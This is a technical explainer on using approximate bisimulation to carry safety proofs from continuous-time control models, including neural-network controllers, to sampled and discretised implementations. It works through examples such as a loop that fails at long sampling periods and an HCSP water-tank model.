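# Approximate bisimulation as a safety check for neural-network controllers: from continuous model to sampled implementation

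## What can go wrong between a verified control model and the program that runs?

Approximate bisimulation is a mathematical relation between two systems that bounds how much their behaviour can differ. Engineers use it to carry a safety proof from one description of a machine to another, typically from continuous-time equations to a program that reads sensors and acts at intervals. Neural networks now steer some drones and robots, and a proof may not carry over as well when the program is a neural network.

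### Plants, controllers and safety proofs

The plant is the physical system being controlled, such as an aircraft, a water tank or a robot's leg. Its state is a list of numbers, such as positions and speeds, that describes it at a given moment. A differential equation, x' = f(x, u), gives the rate x' at which the state x changes while the controller applies the input u. The controller chooses u based on x, u changes the plant's state, and the new state goes back to the controller. Together, the plant and controller form the closed loop.

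In the simplest model, the controller computes its output from the current state at every instant. A computer instead samples the state, computes an output and keeps sending it until the next sample, a scheme called a zero-order hold. The time between updates is the sampling period, h, which varies widely between systems. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) studies ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, with one update per second. The walking policy in *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller* (2026) runs at 50 Hz, so h is 0.02 s. *REFLEX* (2026), a paper on drones that recover from collisions, mentions neural controllers that run at 500 and 650 Hz on small flight computers.

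A closed loop is safe if it never enters a state that its designers count as unsafe. Proving this means showing that the reachable set, which contains every state the loop can enter from its allowed starting states, includes no unsafe state. In the ACAS Xu study, the other aircraft starts on a circle with a radius of 8,000 feet, and a state is unsafe if the two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart. No algorithm can settle such questions for all plants with nonlinear equations, so Clavière and colleagues compute a larger set that certainly contains the reachable one. The loop is safe if this larger set contains no unsafe states; otherwise the result is inconclusive. Test runs cover only the starting states tested, which is why Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, want formal proofs for neural controllers in cars, robots and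 power grids.

Many of these controllers are feedforward ReLU networks, which are functions from state to control. Each node in a hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and applies the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output layer does the same without the ReLU. In an example from Clavière and colleagues, the input (1, 2) gives 12 and −7 in the hidden layer, the ReLU turns −7 into 0, and the output is −0.5 · 12 + 1 · 0 + 2 = −4.

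The Lipschitz constant L of a function bounds how much its output changes per unit change in input. For u = −3x, L is 3, so changing x by 0.1 changes u by 0.3.

### An example that fails at 0.69 seconds

A simple example is the plant x' = x + u, with a single state x and control input u. With u = 0, x grows as e^t. The control law u = −3x gives the closed loop x' = −2x, whose solutions shrink as e^(−2t). The state can start anywhere in |x| ≤ 1, and states with |x| > 1.1 are unsafe. The closed loop is safe because x² changes at the rate 2x · x' = −4x², which is never positive, so |x| never grows. The reachable set is therefore |x| ≤ 1, and the safety margin, the distance from that set to the unsafe states, is 0.1.

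The law is also a small ReLU network. Two hidden nodes compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and the output −3 · ReLU(x) + 3 · ReLU(−x) equals −3x for every x, so neither training nor a poor fit causes the problem that follows.

Now let a program apply the same law every h seconds. For a linear plant the effect of a held input has an exact formula, the one that *FPGA-based LQG controller and hardware-in-the-loop simulator implementation for nanomechanical systems* (2026) uses for a chip that updates every 64 nanoseconds. In the example it gives

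x(next) = e^h · x + (e^h − 1) · u.

The first term is the plant's own growth over h seconds, and the second is the push from the held input. Putting in u = −3x gives

x(next) = (3 − 2e^h) · x.

| Sampling period h | Factor 3 − 2e^h | What happens from x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.79 | shrinks steadily |
| 0.5 s | −0.30 | changes sign at each update, but shrinks |
| ln 2 ≈ 0.693 s | −1 | swings between 1 and −1 for ever |
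| 0.7 s | −1.03 | passes 1.1 during the fourth hold |
| 0.8 s | −1.45 | passes −1.1 during the first hold |

The loop is stable as long as the factor lies between −1 and 1, which means e^h must be below 2. Once h exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 s, each correction overshoots by more than the error it was meant to remove, and the state eventually goes beyond 1.1 from any starting point other than zero. The theorem about x' = −2x is still correct, but its conclusion is false for the program, which is a different system.

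A period of 0.69 s is slow, but the limit gets shorter as the control law gets steeper. For u = −kx with k above 1, the same calculation gives a limit of ln((k + 1)/(k − 1)). With k = 10, the continuous loop's solutions shrink much faster, as e^(−9t), yet the limit for the sampled loop is only 0.20 s. With k = 100, the limit is 0.02 s, the period of a policy that runs at 50 Hz.

The calculation also assumes that the program computes its output instantly. In the ACAS Xu model, a command computed from one sample takes effect only at the next sample. If the running example has that delay and its first command is 0, the state grows uncontrolled for the whole first period and passes 1.1 after ln 1.1, or 0.095 s. A delayed program with h = 0.2 s is therefore unsafe, even though its state eventually settles. Stability fails only when h exceeds ln(4/3), about 0.29 s. Real delays can be much shorter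 than a full period. Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026), in *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, ran forty small networks on a microcontroller and measured 10 to 259 microseconds per output, less than 2.6% of the control period.

### Is fast sampling enough?

Emulation means designing a controller in continuous time and discretising it afterwards. *On uniform asymptotic stability of time-varying parameterized discrete-time cascades* describes practitioners' working assumption that the result will behave well if the program samples fast enough. This holds in the running example, but only because a short calculation determines how fast is enough. Bingöl (2026) makes the general point in *From Asymptotic to Designer-Assigned-Time Control* that stability needs an explicit bound on the sampling interval, not just a belief that the rate is high.

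Safety can be harder to keep than stability. In *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, Bahati, Ong and Ames (2023) simulated an adaptive cruise controller that is provably safe in continuous time. They started the system exactly on the boundary of the safe set, and under sampling it left the set at every frequency they plotted. The cause is the sample-and-hold error, the difference between the state the controller last read and the plant's current state. Faster sampling shrinks this error but doesn't remove it. Bahati and colleagues also prove, under regularity conditions on the plant and the controller, that for any enlargement of the safe set, however slight, a small enough error keeps the system inside the enlarged set.

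A safety margin leaves room for a program's errors. A system that may touch the edge of the unsafe set has no such room, whereas the running example has a margin of 0.1. Approximate bisimulation gives an exact way to compare the margin with the errors. *Approximate Bisimulation and Discretization of Hybrid CSP* (Yan, Jiao and colleagues, 2016) shows that if two systems match within a tolerance ε, and the reachable set of one lies further than ε from the unsafe states, the other is also safe.

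### Two things called a discrete implementation

In some of the literature, "discrete implementation" means a program that includes the plant as well as the controller. In *Formally Verified C Code Generation from Hybrid Communicating Sequential Processes*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024) generate C code from models written in HCSP, a language that combines differential equations with communicating programs. The code replaces the differential equations with numerical steps, so the discretised plant and the controller run together.

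In *Formalising the Continuous/Discrete Modeling Step* (2011), Banach, Zhu and colleagues make only the control discrete and keep the plant continuous. Their example is a train that brakes with steadily increasing force. Under the continuous law, it covers two thirds of its initial speed times its stopping time. If a controller instead raises the force in N equal steps and holds it constant between steps, the train stops short by 1/(4N) of that distance. A train at 30 m/s that takes a minute to stop covers 1,200 m under the continuous law and 1,170 m with ten steps.

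Confusing the step of the numerical model with the sampling period of the controller can hide a failure completely. Wang and colleagues integrate with the 4-stage Runge–Kutta method. Applied to x' = −2x with a step of 0.8 s, this method multiplies the state by 0.27 at each step, not far from the exact value of 0.20, so the simulation settles. But a real plant whose controller holds its output for 0.8 s multiplies its state by −1.45 over each period, so it diverges. An HCSP model can avoid this error by describing the periodic controller explicitly, so that the numerical steps only have to approximate the plant between updates. *Stabilization of cyber-physical systems* (2023) explicitly distinguishes the two step sizes. In the humanoid example, the policy updates every 0.02 s, while the simulator advances the body in steps of 0.001 s, so each output is held for twenty steps.

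For a deployed machine, the relevant system is the program together with the continuous plant it controls. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) models its neural control loops this way, using a differential equation for the plant and holding the network's output constant over each control interval.

### Which continuous system did the proof cover?

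The continuous specification, meaning the continuous-time closed loop that has been proved safe, may include the neural network itself, acting at every instant. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) trains and verifies controllers of this kind. When the specification includes the network, it and the program use the same function from state to control, and they differ only in when they evaluate it and with what arithmetic. The drawback is that the original safety proof has to account for the network.

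Alternatively, the specification contains a simpler or older control law, which the network imitates. In ACAS Xu, 45 networks totalling about 3 megabytes replace lookup tables of more than 2 gigabytes. In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) use a network to imitate a controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step, which is often too slow for small hardware. They treat the difference between the two outputs as a disturbance on the plant's input, and design the original controller to withstand any disturbance up to a fixed size. This kind of proof does not require analysing the network's internals, but it needs a bound, valid over the whole region where the system operates, on the network error η, the largest difference between the two outputs given the same state. Alsmeier and colleagues model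 the plant in discrete time, so their proof does not cover a continuous plant's motion between samples.

### Where the differences come from

A program can differ from its specification for reasons other than sampling and delay. Numerical integration adds an error wherever code simulates the plant. Rounding changes the controller's arithmetic, so the deployed network computes a slightly different function from the verified one. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 can come to 0 in double precision, but comes to 1 if the computer does the subtraction first. *Synthesis of Minimal Error Control Software* (2012) treats rounding as the dominant error and sets the sampling error to zero, on the ground that typical embedded controllers sample every few milliseconds or faster. Engineers may compress a network after verifying it so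 that it fits on a small processor, and Cao and colleagues warn that this invalidates any guarantee the original network had. The plant model may also be wrong, and Cao and colleagues count the mismatch between simulation and reality among the major obstacles to deployment. Comparing the specification with the program does not reveal errors in the plant model, because both contain the same plant equations.

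## What does approximate bisimulation guarantee?

If two systems are approximately bisimilar with tolerance ε, every state that one can reach lies within ε of a state that the other can reach. So if one system is proven to stay more than ε away from every unsafe state, the other is safe too. Approximate bisimulation relaxes exact bisimulation, which computer scientists use to show that two systems behave identically.

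### Why exact matching fails

Bisimulation compares transition systems, which have a set of states, some of them initial, and labelled moves between states. An observation map picks out the part of each state to compare. In *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, Girard and Pappas (2007) treat a differential equation as a transition system by using durations as labels. A state x has a move labelled d to a state y if the solution starting at x reaches y after d seconds. In the continuous loop of the running example, x' = −2x, the state 1 has a move labelled 0.1 to e^(−0.2), or about 0.819. The state of the sampled loop also contains the held output and the time since the last update, but its observation is just x.

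An exact bisimulation between two systems is a set of pairs of states, one from each system. The two states in a pair have the same observation. If either state has a move, the other has a move with the same label, and the resulting states are also a pair in the set. The systems are bisimilar if every initial state of each system is paired with an initial state of the other.

Exact bisimulation works well for programs with finitely many states, but it is too strict for systems with real-valued states. With a sampling period of 0.1 s, the sampled loop goes from 1 to 0.790 in the first period, while the continuous loop goes to 0.819. Because these observations differ, the two loops are not exactly bisimilar. Even a rounding error in the fifteenth decimal place would be enough to fail the test.

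### The definition with tolerances

Yan and colleagues allow a tolerance h on timing and a tolerance ε on observed states. In their definition, a set of pairs is an (h, ε)-approximate bisimulation if every pair (p, q) meets three conditions:

1. The observations of p and q are at most ε apart.
2. For every move of p, there is a move of q whose duration differs by at most h, and the two new states form a pair in the set.
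3. For every move of q, there is a move of p that matches it in the same way.

As before, every initial state of either system needs a partner among the initial states of the other. A move that takes no time, such as an assignment or a message, can be matched only by another move that takes no time. The matching system may also take internal steps before and after its move.

The timing tolerance and the step size share a letter because a tolerance of one step lets the discretised model match the continuous system's moves. Suppose the model can only advance 0.1 s at a time, and the continuous system moves for 0.04 s. The model can stay where it is, which counts as a move of duration 0 and differs by 0.04 s. If the continuous system then moves for another 0.04 s, the model can take a full step, which differs by 0.06 s. Both differences are within the 0.1 s tolerance.

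However, h limits the timing difference for each move separately, so after 100 moves the two clocks could be 100h apart. This doesn't matter if the unsafe states are fixed, because safety then depends only on whether the system ever enters them. If the danger moves, like another vehicle crossing the road, its position has to be part of the observed state.

Girard and Pappas introduced the tolerance on observations but required identical labels, so their version has h = 0. Julius, D'Innocenzo and colleagues (2009) introduced the timing tolerance in *Approximate equivalence and synchronization of metric transition systems* by defining a distance between labels as well. They had in mind networked systems, where random communication delays make strict simultaneity unrealistic. Unlike the notation used here, theirs uses ε for the tolerance on labels and δ for the tolerance on observations. Engineers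 who test systems use a similar idea called conformance, which measures how far two output trajectories deviate in both time and space. In *Towards composition of conformant systems*, Abbas and Fainekos (2015) relate conformance to a generalised form of approximate simulation, the one-directional version of approximate bisimulation.

### Why a margin larger than ε is enough

To prove this, take any state that the implementation can reach, and list the states on the way to it from an initial state. That initial state is paired with an initial state of the specification. Each move the implementation makes from a paired state has a matching move in the specification, and the new states also form a pair. The last state is therefore paired with a state that the specification can reach, and their observations are at most ε apart.

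If the specification's safety margin is larger than ε, the implementation is safe, because it could reach an unsafe state only if the specification could reach a state within ε of it. This argument doesn't depend on timing, so Julius and colleagues get the same bound on the reachable sets for every value of the timing tolerance.

In the running example, we can pair the states that the two loops reach at the same time from the same start. With a period of 0.1 s and starting states in |x| ≤ 1, the gap between paired states peaks at 0.061 after half a second. This is below the margin of 0.1, so the proof carries over to the sampled loop. With a period of 0.2 s the gap reaches 0.139, and the argument fails. The sampled loop is safe at every period up to 0.69 s, but this comparison can only show that up to about 0.15 s, so a failed comparison is not evidence that the program is unsafe. Part of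 the gap at 0.2 s comes from timing, since both loops pass through the same states on their way to 0 and the sampled one gets there sooner. A tolerance on durations can absorb some of this difference.

Julius and colleagues prove that tolerances add up along a chain of systems. If the first system matches the second with one pair of tolerances, and the second matches the third with another, then the first matches the third with the corresponding sums. An engineer can therefore bound the effects of sampling and rounding separately and add the bounds. If the tolerance is 0.061 for sampling and 0.02 for rounding, the total of 0.081 is within a margin of 0.1.

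The guarantee covers only states that appear in the transition systems. If every move of the model lasts exactly one sampling period, the model contains no states between samples, so the guarantee does not apply between samples. The pairing in the running example avoids this by including moves of every duration.

### One direction or both

The safety proof uses only one direction of the definition, in which the specification has to match every move of the implementation. A relation that satisfies this direction is called an approximate simulation.

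The reverse direction guarantees that the implementation can do everything the specification can, to within ε. Suppose a specification allows a drone either to wait on its pad or to take off. A program that waits forever passes the safety check, because the specification can match everything it does. The program fails the reverse check because it can't match the take-off.

The second direction also matters when engineers use a simplified model to design a controller. Saharsh, Belamfedel Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Stochastic Interconnected Systems*, point out that if the relation holds in only one direction, failing to find a controller for the simplified model doesn't rule out a controller for the real system. For controller design, researchers use a variant called alternating simulation, which distinguishes the inputs the controller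 sets from the outcomes it can't control.

For some closed loops, approximate simulation in one direction implies it in the other. Girard and Pappas call a system deterministic if it has a single initial state and at most one outcome for every state and label. A loop without disturbances that starts from a known state meets this condition. If two such loops can both run for any length of time, and durations have to match exactly, every move has only one possible match, so pairs of states that satisfy the simulation conditions in one direction also satisfy them in the other.

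Safety depends only on the reachable sets, but Girard and Pappas note that the exact distance between two reachable sets is impossible to compute for most infinite systems. A relation between states gives an upper bound on this distance, and one can check the relation by matching moves one at a time.

### Properties that do not carry over

Keeping an implementation within ε of its specification at all times does not guarantee that it preserves properties that depend on exact limits or sums over time. For example, the specification may converge to a point while the implementation keeps moving forever within ε of that point.

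Passivity is another such property. A passive system can't give out more energy than it has stored and taken in. Formally, it has a stored energy V that is never negative, and over any period V grows by at most the integral of u · y, where u is the input and y the output. Engineers like passivity because two passive systems connected in a feedback loop are passive together, while two stable systems connected this way may be unstable.

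In *Passivity Degradation In Discrete Control Implementations*, Xu, Ozay and Gupta (2015) studied what happens to passivity when a program replaces a continuous controller. They measure it with two indices, ν and ρ, which change the limit on energy growth from u · y to u · y − ν|u|² − ρ|y|². Positive indices indicate an excess of passivity, and negative indices a shortage.

Sampling reduces this reserve. In the simplest case, with ρ = 0, a sampling period of h reduces ν to ν − γh, where γ limits how strongly the output can change in response to the input. If ν = 0.5 and γ = 2, a period of 0.1 s reduces ν to 0.3, and a period of 0.25 s reduces it to 0.

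The rounded controller is approximately bisimilar to the sampled one, but its energy inequality holds only with an extra constant α at every step. Part of α comes from the difference in stored energy between two states that are ε apart, and that part shrinks with ε but disappears only at ε = 0. The program may therefore create a little energy at each step, with no limit on the total over a long run. Xu and colleagues can still prove the weaker result that the state remains bounded if both indices stay positive, the input is bounded, and large states always show up in the output.

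### How to find the relation

For finite systems, a simple algorithm finds the largest approximate bisimulation for a given ε. It starts with all pairs of states whose observations are within ε of each other, and deletes every pair in which one state has a move that the other can't match. Each deletion may leave other moves without a match, so the algorithm repeats this step until nothing changes. The remaining pairs form the bisimulation. For infinite systems, the algorithm may never end.

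Girard and Pappas therefore look for a function V(p, q) of two states, one from each system, which they call a bisimulation function. It has two properties:

- V(p, q) is at least as large as the distance between the observations of p and q.
- For every move of one system, the other has a matching move after which V is no larger than before.

All pairs with V ≤ ε then form an approximate bisimulation with tolerance ε. Their observations are at most ε apart because V is at least the distance between them, and V is still at most ε after any pair of matching moves. V is similar to a Lyapunov function, which proves stability because it never increases along a trajectory. To find ε, one pairs each initial state with the partner that gives the smallest V, then takes the largest of these values. For two deterministic systems compared at equal times, the smallest possible V is the greatest distance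 between the two runs from now on. The 0.061 in the running example is a value of this function.

Girard and Pappas tried the method on a linear system with 100 state variables, using a smaller model to prove it safe. Their first model kept only the six dimensions in which the system is unstable. Its tolerance was larger than the distance to the unsafe set, so the test was inconclusive, although the system was safe. A model with ten dimensions was accurate enough to prove safety. The proof took about 4 seconds, including the time to compute V and the tolerance, while computing the reachable set of the full system took 51 seconds. They note that a cruder model is enough when the system has a larger margin.

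For linear systems like this one, we can find V by solving a matrix equation. No such method exists for nonlinear systems in general, and a neural network makes the closed loop nonlinear.

### Incremental stability

A system is incrementally stable if any two of its trajectories converge towards each other. Yan and colleagues write this as

|X(t, x) − X(t, y)| ≤ β(|x − y|, t),

where X(t, x) is the state at time t after starting from x. The bound β increases with the initial gap and falls to zero as time passes. In the simplest case it is e^(−λt) · |x − y|, and λ is called the contraction rate. The loop x' = −2x has λ = 2. Its plant, x' = x + u, is not incrementally stable by itself, since under the same input any gap grows as e^t. The controller makes the difference, so for a safety proof about a controlled machine it is the closed loop that needs the property.

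Ordinary stability, where every trajectory converges to one resting point, is not enough. *Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems* (Coppola, Schnitzer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that replaces x by 0.5x and y by 0.5y + 0.5x² at each step. Both x and y always converge to 0. But two runs that start with the same y and with x at 100 and 101 have y values 100.5 apart after one step. If x starts at 1,000 and 1,001 instead, the y values are 1,000.5 apart. The initial gap is 1 in both cases, so no bound that depends only on the initial gap and the time can hold on the whole plane.

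Incremental stability matters because it stops errors from piling up. Suppose that each step of length h adds a new error of at most r, for example from rounding. If the gap before a step is at most ε, contraction shrinks it to e^(−λh) · ε, and the new error brings it to at most e^(−λh) · ε + r. This is no larger than ε if

ε = r / (1 − e^(−λh)).

The same reasoning applies to every later step, so one ε holds for all time. With λ = 2, h = 0.1 s and r = 0.01, ε is 0.055. If gaps neither shrank nor grew, the same errors could add up to 10 after a thousand steps, and if gaps grew, the total could increase exponentially. Yan and colleagues also rely on a stability condition in their theorem that a small enough step exists for HCSP models.

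### When does a matching finite model exist?

Much of the theory of approximate bisimulation is about replacing a continuous system with a finite one, which a computer can search completely. Pola, Girard and Tabuada (2007), in *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for nonlinear control systems*, proved that every incrementally stable control system has an approximately bisimilar symbolic model, in which each state stands for a region of the continuous state space. If the state space is bounded, the model is finite. For systems under digital control, they assume a stronger property, incremental input-to-state stability, which also limits how far two trajectories can separate when their inputs differ. This stronger assumption makes it possible to build the model by rounding the inputs to a grid.

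Xu and colleagues state a condition of this kind for a grid of states with spacing s and a sampling period h:

β(ε, h) + (effect of rounding the inputs) + s/2 ≤ ε.

The condition has the same form as the calculation above. The old gap shrinks during the period, rounding adds new errors, and the total must not exceed ε. The loop x' = −2x has no outside input, so the middle term is zero. For h = 0.1 s and ε = 0.05, the grid spacing s can be at most 0.018, so the interval from −1 to 1 needs about 110 grid points. A system with six state variables and the same range and spacing in each would need 110^6 points, or nearly 2 trillion. Xu and colleagues call this exponential growth a major limitation, so they apply the method only to the controller and leave the plant continuous. Both systems in their condition move in steps of exactly h, so it limits the gap at the sampling instants but not between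 them.

A weaker guarantee is possible without stability. *Symbolic models for nonlinear control systems* (2010) replaces incremental stability with incremental forward completeness, a much weaker assumption. It requires a bound on the gap between two trajectories in terms of their initial gap and the difference in their inputs, but the bound may grow with time, so the plant x' = x + u qualifies. Some symbolic model can then match every move of the real system, which is enough for safety proofs. A controller designed for the model also works on the real system, because the real system matches the model in the alternating sense. These two relations together are weaker than a bisimulation because the model may have behaviour that the real system lacks. The model may therefore look unsafe or impossible to control when the real system is neither.

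### A tolerance that varies with the state

Coppola and colleagues avoid the stability requirement in another way, by letting ε depend on the state. Their simplest example is a system that doubles x at each step, starting from any x ≥ 1. Any gap between two runs also doubles at each step, so no fixed ε can work. But the intervals from 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on cover all the states, and each step maps one interval exactly onto the next. If the midpoint represents its interval, the error is never more than a third of the midpoint's value, so the relation holds forever with a tolerance that grows with the state.

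A variable tolerance also reduces the number of states needed when the region is bounded. In an example using the same system between 1 and 16, the required tolerance is 0.5 near 1 and rises to 3 near 13. A single ε would have to be 0.5 across the whole region, which takes 32 states, while the variable tolerance takes only 8. For a safety proof, the tolerance at each state only has to be smaller than the distance from that state to the unsafe ones, so an engineer could use a fine model near the unsafe states and a coarse one elsewhere.

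They state in their abstract that such models exist for all systems that are incrementally uniformly bounded, which means that the gap between two trajectories stays below a fixed function of the initial gap but need not shrink. The theorem is narrower because it also assumes that the system has a stable resting point, that the region of interest is bounded and closed, and that every trajectory from the region converges to that point. A second version drops the resting point but assumes that every trajectory leaves the region within a fixed number of steps. In the proof, these assumptions replace contraction. Away from the resting point, a trajectory passes through only finitely many cells of the model, so errors add up only finitely many times, and making the earlier cells smaller brings the total below any chosen limit.

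The algorithm that Coppola and colleagues built on this proof proposes cells and tolerances from sampled transitions. A solver then searches for a state that violates the conditions, and the algorithm corrects the proposal until the solver finds none. Other researchers represent the relation itself as a neural network. On a two-dimensional benchmark, Coppola and colleagues' algorithm needed 171 states, compared with 400 for a uniform grid from earlier work. On a linear system, an older method for variable tolerances gave smaller models. At the strictest setting, it needed 491 states and took 148 seconds, while the new algorithm needed 1,431 states and took 93 seconds. All the test systems have two state variables. The solver usually works only for problems with fewer than six to eight variables and low-degree polynomials, which are far simpler than a closed loop containing a large neural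 network.

### Systems with noise

Real sensors and machines are noisy, so two runs from the same state will differ. Saharsh and colleagues prove that a noisy discrete-time system can nevertheless be approximately bisimilar to its noise-free version. They assume that the noise is bounded and independent from one step to the next. They also assume incremental stability on average, meaning that the expected gap between two runs, raised to some power q, shrinks to a level set by the noise. The theorem also requires the resulting bound on the gap to be within the chosen tolerance.

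Their ε bounds an average, so the safety-transfer theorem no longer applies directly. At any given step, the q-th root of the expected q-th power of the distance is at most ε, but the distance in a single run may exceed ε. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the distance reaches the safety margin m at that step is at most (ε/m)^q. With ε = 0.02 and m = 0.1, this bound is 20% for q = 1 and 4% for q = 2. The probability that the system becomes unsafe at some point during a long run can be much higher, and bounding it requires a separate argument.

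Saharsh and colleagues also make finite models easier to build by treating a large system as a network of smaller ones. They model each part separately and prove that the relations for the parts combine into a relation for the whole system. In a case study on heating control with six to fourteen connected rooms, the usual method of modelling the whole building at once failed beyond ten rooms, while theirs continued to work.

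## How is a verified continuous model turned into code within a set tolerance?

The most fully worked-out method for turning a continuous model into code uses HCSP. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and their collaborators have developed it in a series of papers since 2016. An earlier paper, *Sound Code Generation from Communicating Hybrid Models* (Hur, Kim and colleagues, 2004), used CHARON, another language for systems that mix equations and programs. In *Synthesizing SystemC Code from Delay Hybrid CSP*, Yan, Jiao and colleagues (2017) note that the correctness criterion for a later CHARON generator works in only one direction, so the code may lack some of the model's behaviour. The HCSP researchers aim for a match in both directions.

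### A water tank in HCSP

HCSP adds differential equations to CSP, Tony Hoare's language for programs that run in parallel and exchange messages. An HCSP model is a set of processes that share no variables. Each process can assign values, wait, test conditions, repeat steps, and send or receive messages. It can also let its state follow a differential equation until a message interrupts it or a condition on the state, called the guard, becomes false.

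The example that Yan and colleagues used in 2016 is a water tank that always drains and has a valve for refilling. With their parameters, and taking time in seconds, the water level d follows

d' = 2 − 0.45 · √d with the valve open, and d' = −0.45 · √d with the valve closed.

A controller reads the level in a tank once a second. It closes the valve if the level is at least 5.9, opens it if the level is at most 4.1, and otherwise leaves it alone. The tank starts at 4.5 with the valve open, and the level has to stay between 3.3 and 6.6. Because the controller is already a periodic program, the method only has to replace the tank's equations with a numerical approximation, whose step is h.

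Engineers can also draw a system as a diagram, for example in Simulink, translate the diagram into HCSP and prove the translated model safe with a theorem prover. The MARS toolchain, which Chen, Han and colleagues described in 2015, supports modelling, analysis and verification of such systems.

### Replacing the equations with Euler steps

The 2016 method uses the Euler method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation numerically. The program treats the rate of change as constant during each step, so it repeatedly sets x to x + h · f(x) and waits h seconds. For the loop x' = −2x, a step of 0.1 s takes x from 1 to 0.8, while the exact value is 0.819.

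Suppose the program's starting value is off by at most ξ. After a time T, its error is at most

e^(LT) · ξ + (h/2) · max|x''| · (e^(LT) − 1)/L,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of f and x'' is the rate at which the slope x' changes. This holds for small enough steps. A single step from an exact value misses by at most (h²/2) · max|x''|, because the Euler method ignores the change in slope. Any gap that already exists grows by a factor of at most 1 + hL per step, and therefore by at most e^(LT) over the whole time. The second term adds up the errors of all the steps, including their later growth.

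This bound grows exponentially with T, so it is useless for a run that never ends. Yan and colleagues therefore assume that every differential equation in the model is stable in the ordinary sense, from any starting point. After some time T, the true state stays within ε of the equilibrium, so the program sets x to that point and stops calculating. This method doesn't need incremental stability, because the numerical errors only have to stay small up to time T.

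For x' = −2x starting at 1, with ε = 0.1, the state comes within 0.1 of zero after 1.15 s, and the bound on the Euler error up to then is 9h. The continuous state also moves by up to 2h during a step, while the program's value stays constant. The total, 11h, is below 0.1 if h is at most 0.009 s. For ε = 0.01, the same calculation gives a step of about 0.0001 s, so a tolerance ten times smaller requires about ninety times as many steps per second. The true Euler error never exceeds about 0.37h. The bound is so much larger because L measures only how steep f is, not whether trajectories converge, as they do in this loop.

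The cut-off at T also lets Yan and colleagues check whether two HCSP models are approximately bisimilar. With a fixed time step and starting state, each model has finitely many states before T, so an algorithm that deletes unmatched pairs always finishes.

### Keeping both versions on the same branch

A small numerical error can have a large effect if it changes the outcome of a test. Suppose the tank's true level is 5.85 when the controller reads it, but 5.95 in the discretised model. Over the next second, the real valve stays open and the level rises to 6.72, while in the model the valve closes and the level falls to 4.90. The gap grows from 0.1 to 1.8, and a smaller h would not help if the true level were close enough to the threshold of 5.9.

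Yan and colleagues rule this out with a condition they call "robustly safe", which concerns tests on the state rather than safety in the ordinary sense. It has two parameters, a distance c and a time δ. Whenever the program tests the state to choose a branch, the true state must be more than c from the boundary where the result changes. If ε is smaller than c, the discretised state lies on the same side of the boundary, so both versions take the same branch.

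When a guard ends a differential equation, the discretised state might cross the guard's boundary slightly before the true state does and stop too early, so Yan and colleagues widen the guard by ε. For example, an equation that runs while x > 2 would instead run while x > 2 − ε. The program may now stop too late, or not at all if the true state only touches the boundary and turns back. The robustly safe condition therefore also requires that the state, if it kept following the same equation, would get at least 2c past the boundary within a time δ.

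The main theorem applies to a model that is robustly safe from a given initial state and whose differential equations are all stable and have Lipschitz constants. For any ε below c, some step size h makes the model and its discretised version (h, ε)-approximately bisimilar. The proof goes through HCSP one construct at a time and shows that each turns an error proportional to h into another error proportional to h. For example, the assignment u := −3x triples the error, and a loop can multiply it only a limited number of times. The total error is Mh for some constant M, so a small enough h keeps it below ε.

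The published conditions contradict each other for equations that end because their own guard fails, so they work only for equations that a message interrupts. Besides the theorem, Yan and colleagues state an error condition, Sδ + Mh ≤ ε, where S is the highest speed at which the state changes. Since ε has to be less than c, Sδ must be less than c. But the state also has to get 2c past the boundary within δ, which is possible only if Sδ is more than 2c.

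Yan and colleagues acknowledge part of this in their 2017 paper. They require a step between δ/2 and δ whenever δ is positive, and say there may be no suitable step. If no equation ends through its guard, δ is 0 and a small enough step always works. This holds for the water tank and for any plant that runs until a periodic controller takes its next sample.

### What the water tank results show

Yan and colleagues calculated the range of levels in the discretised tank model and widened it by ε at both ends, so that it certainly contains the levels of the original model.

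| Tolerance ε | Step h | Range for the original tank | Within 3.3 to 6.6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.21 to 6.70 | no |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 3.32 to 6.57 | yes |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 3.38 to 6.51 | yes |

At the finest setting, the discretised tank stays between 3.43 and 6.46. This leaves a safety margin of about 0.13, so the tank can't be proved safe with a tolerance of 0.2, even though it is safe. The proof checks the discrete model and transfers the result to the continuous one. Code generation goes in the opposite direction, and approximate bisimulation allows both.

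The robustness parameters in this example, δ = 0.5 and c = 0.24, came from simulation, not a proof. Solving the tank's equations gives readings of 5.49, 6.39, 5.31, 4.32 and 3.43 in the first five seconds. The fourth is only 0.22 from the threshold at 4.1, so c = 0.24 is slightly too large. All three tolerances in the table are below 0.22, so this mistake does not affect the results, but a tolerance of 0.23 would have wrongly looked acceptable.

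The results also depend on the tank starting at exactly 4.5. If it starts at 4.9, the first reading is 5.86, the valve stays open for another second, and the level reaches 6.7, which exceeds the limit even in the continuous model. A start near 4.95 puts the first reading exactly on the threshold of 5.9, where the robustly safe condition fails for every c. A theorem about one initial state therefore provides little information about a tank that may start anywhere between 4.5 and 5.

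### Delays and SystemC

The 2017 paper extends the method to differential equations with delays. In its version of the tank, the outflow depends on both the current level and the level 0.1 s earlier. Yan and colleagues find the step size h by trial, starting with h equal to the delay. They simulate the system and calculate an error bound at every step. If the bounds at two neighbouring steps span more than ε, they halve h and start again. For ε = 0.2 and a run of 10 s, two halvings give h = 0.025 s. This procedure doesn't need the exponential formula because it bounds the error along the simulated run.

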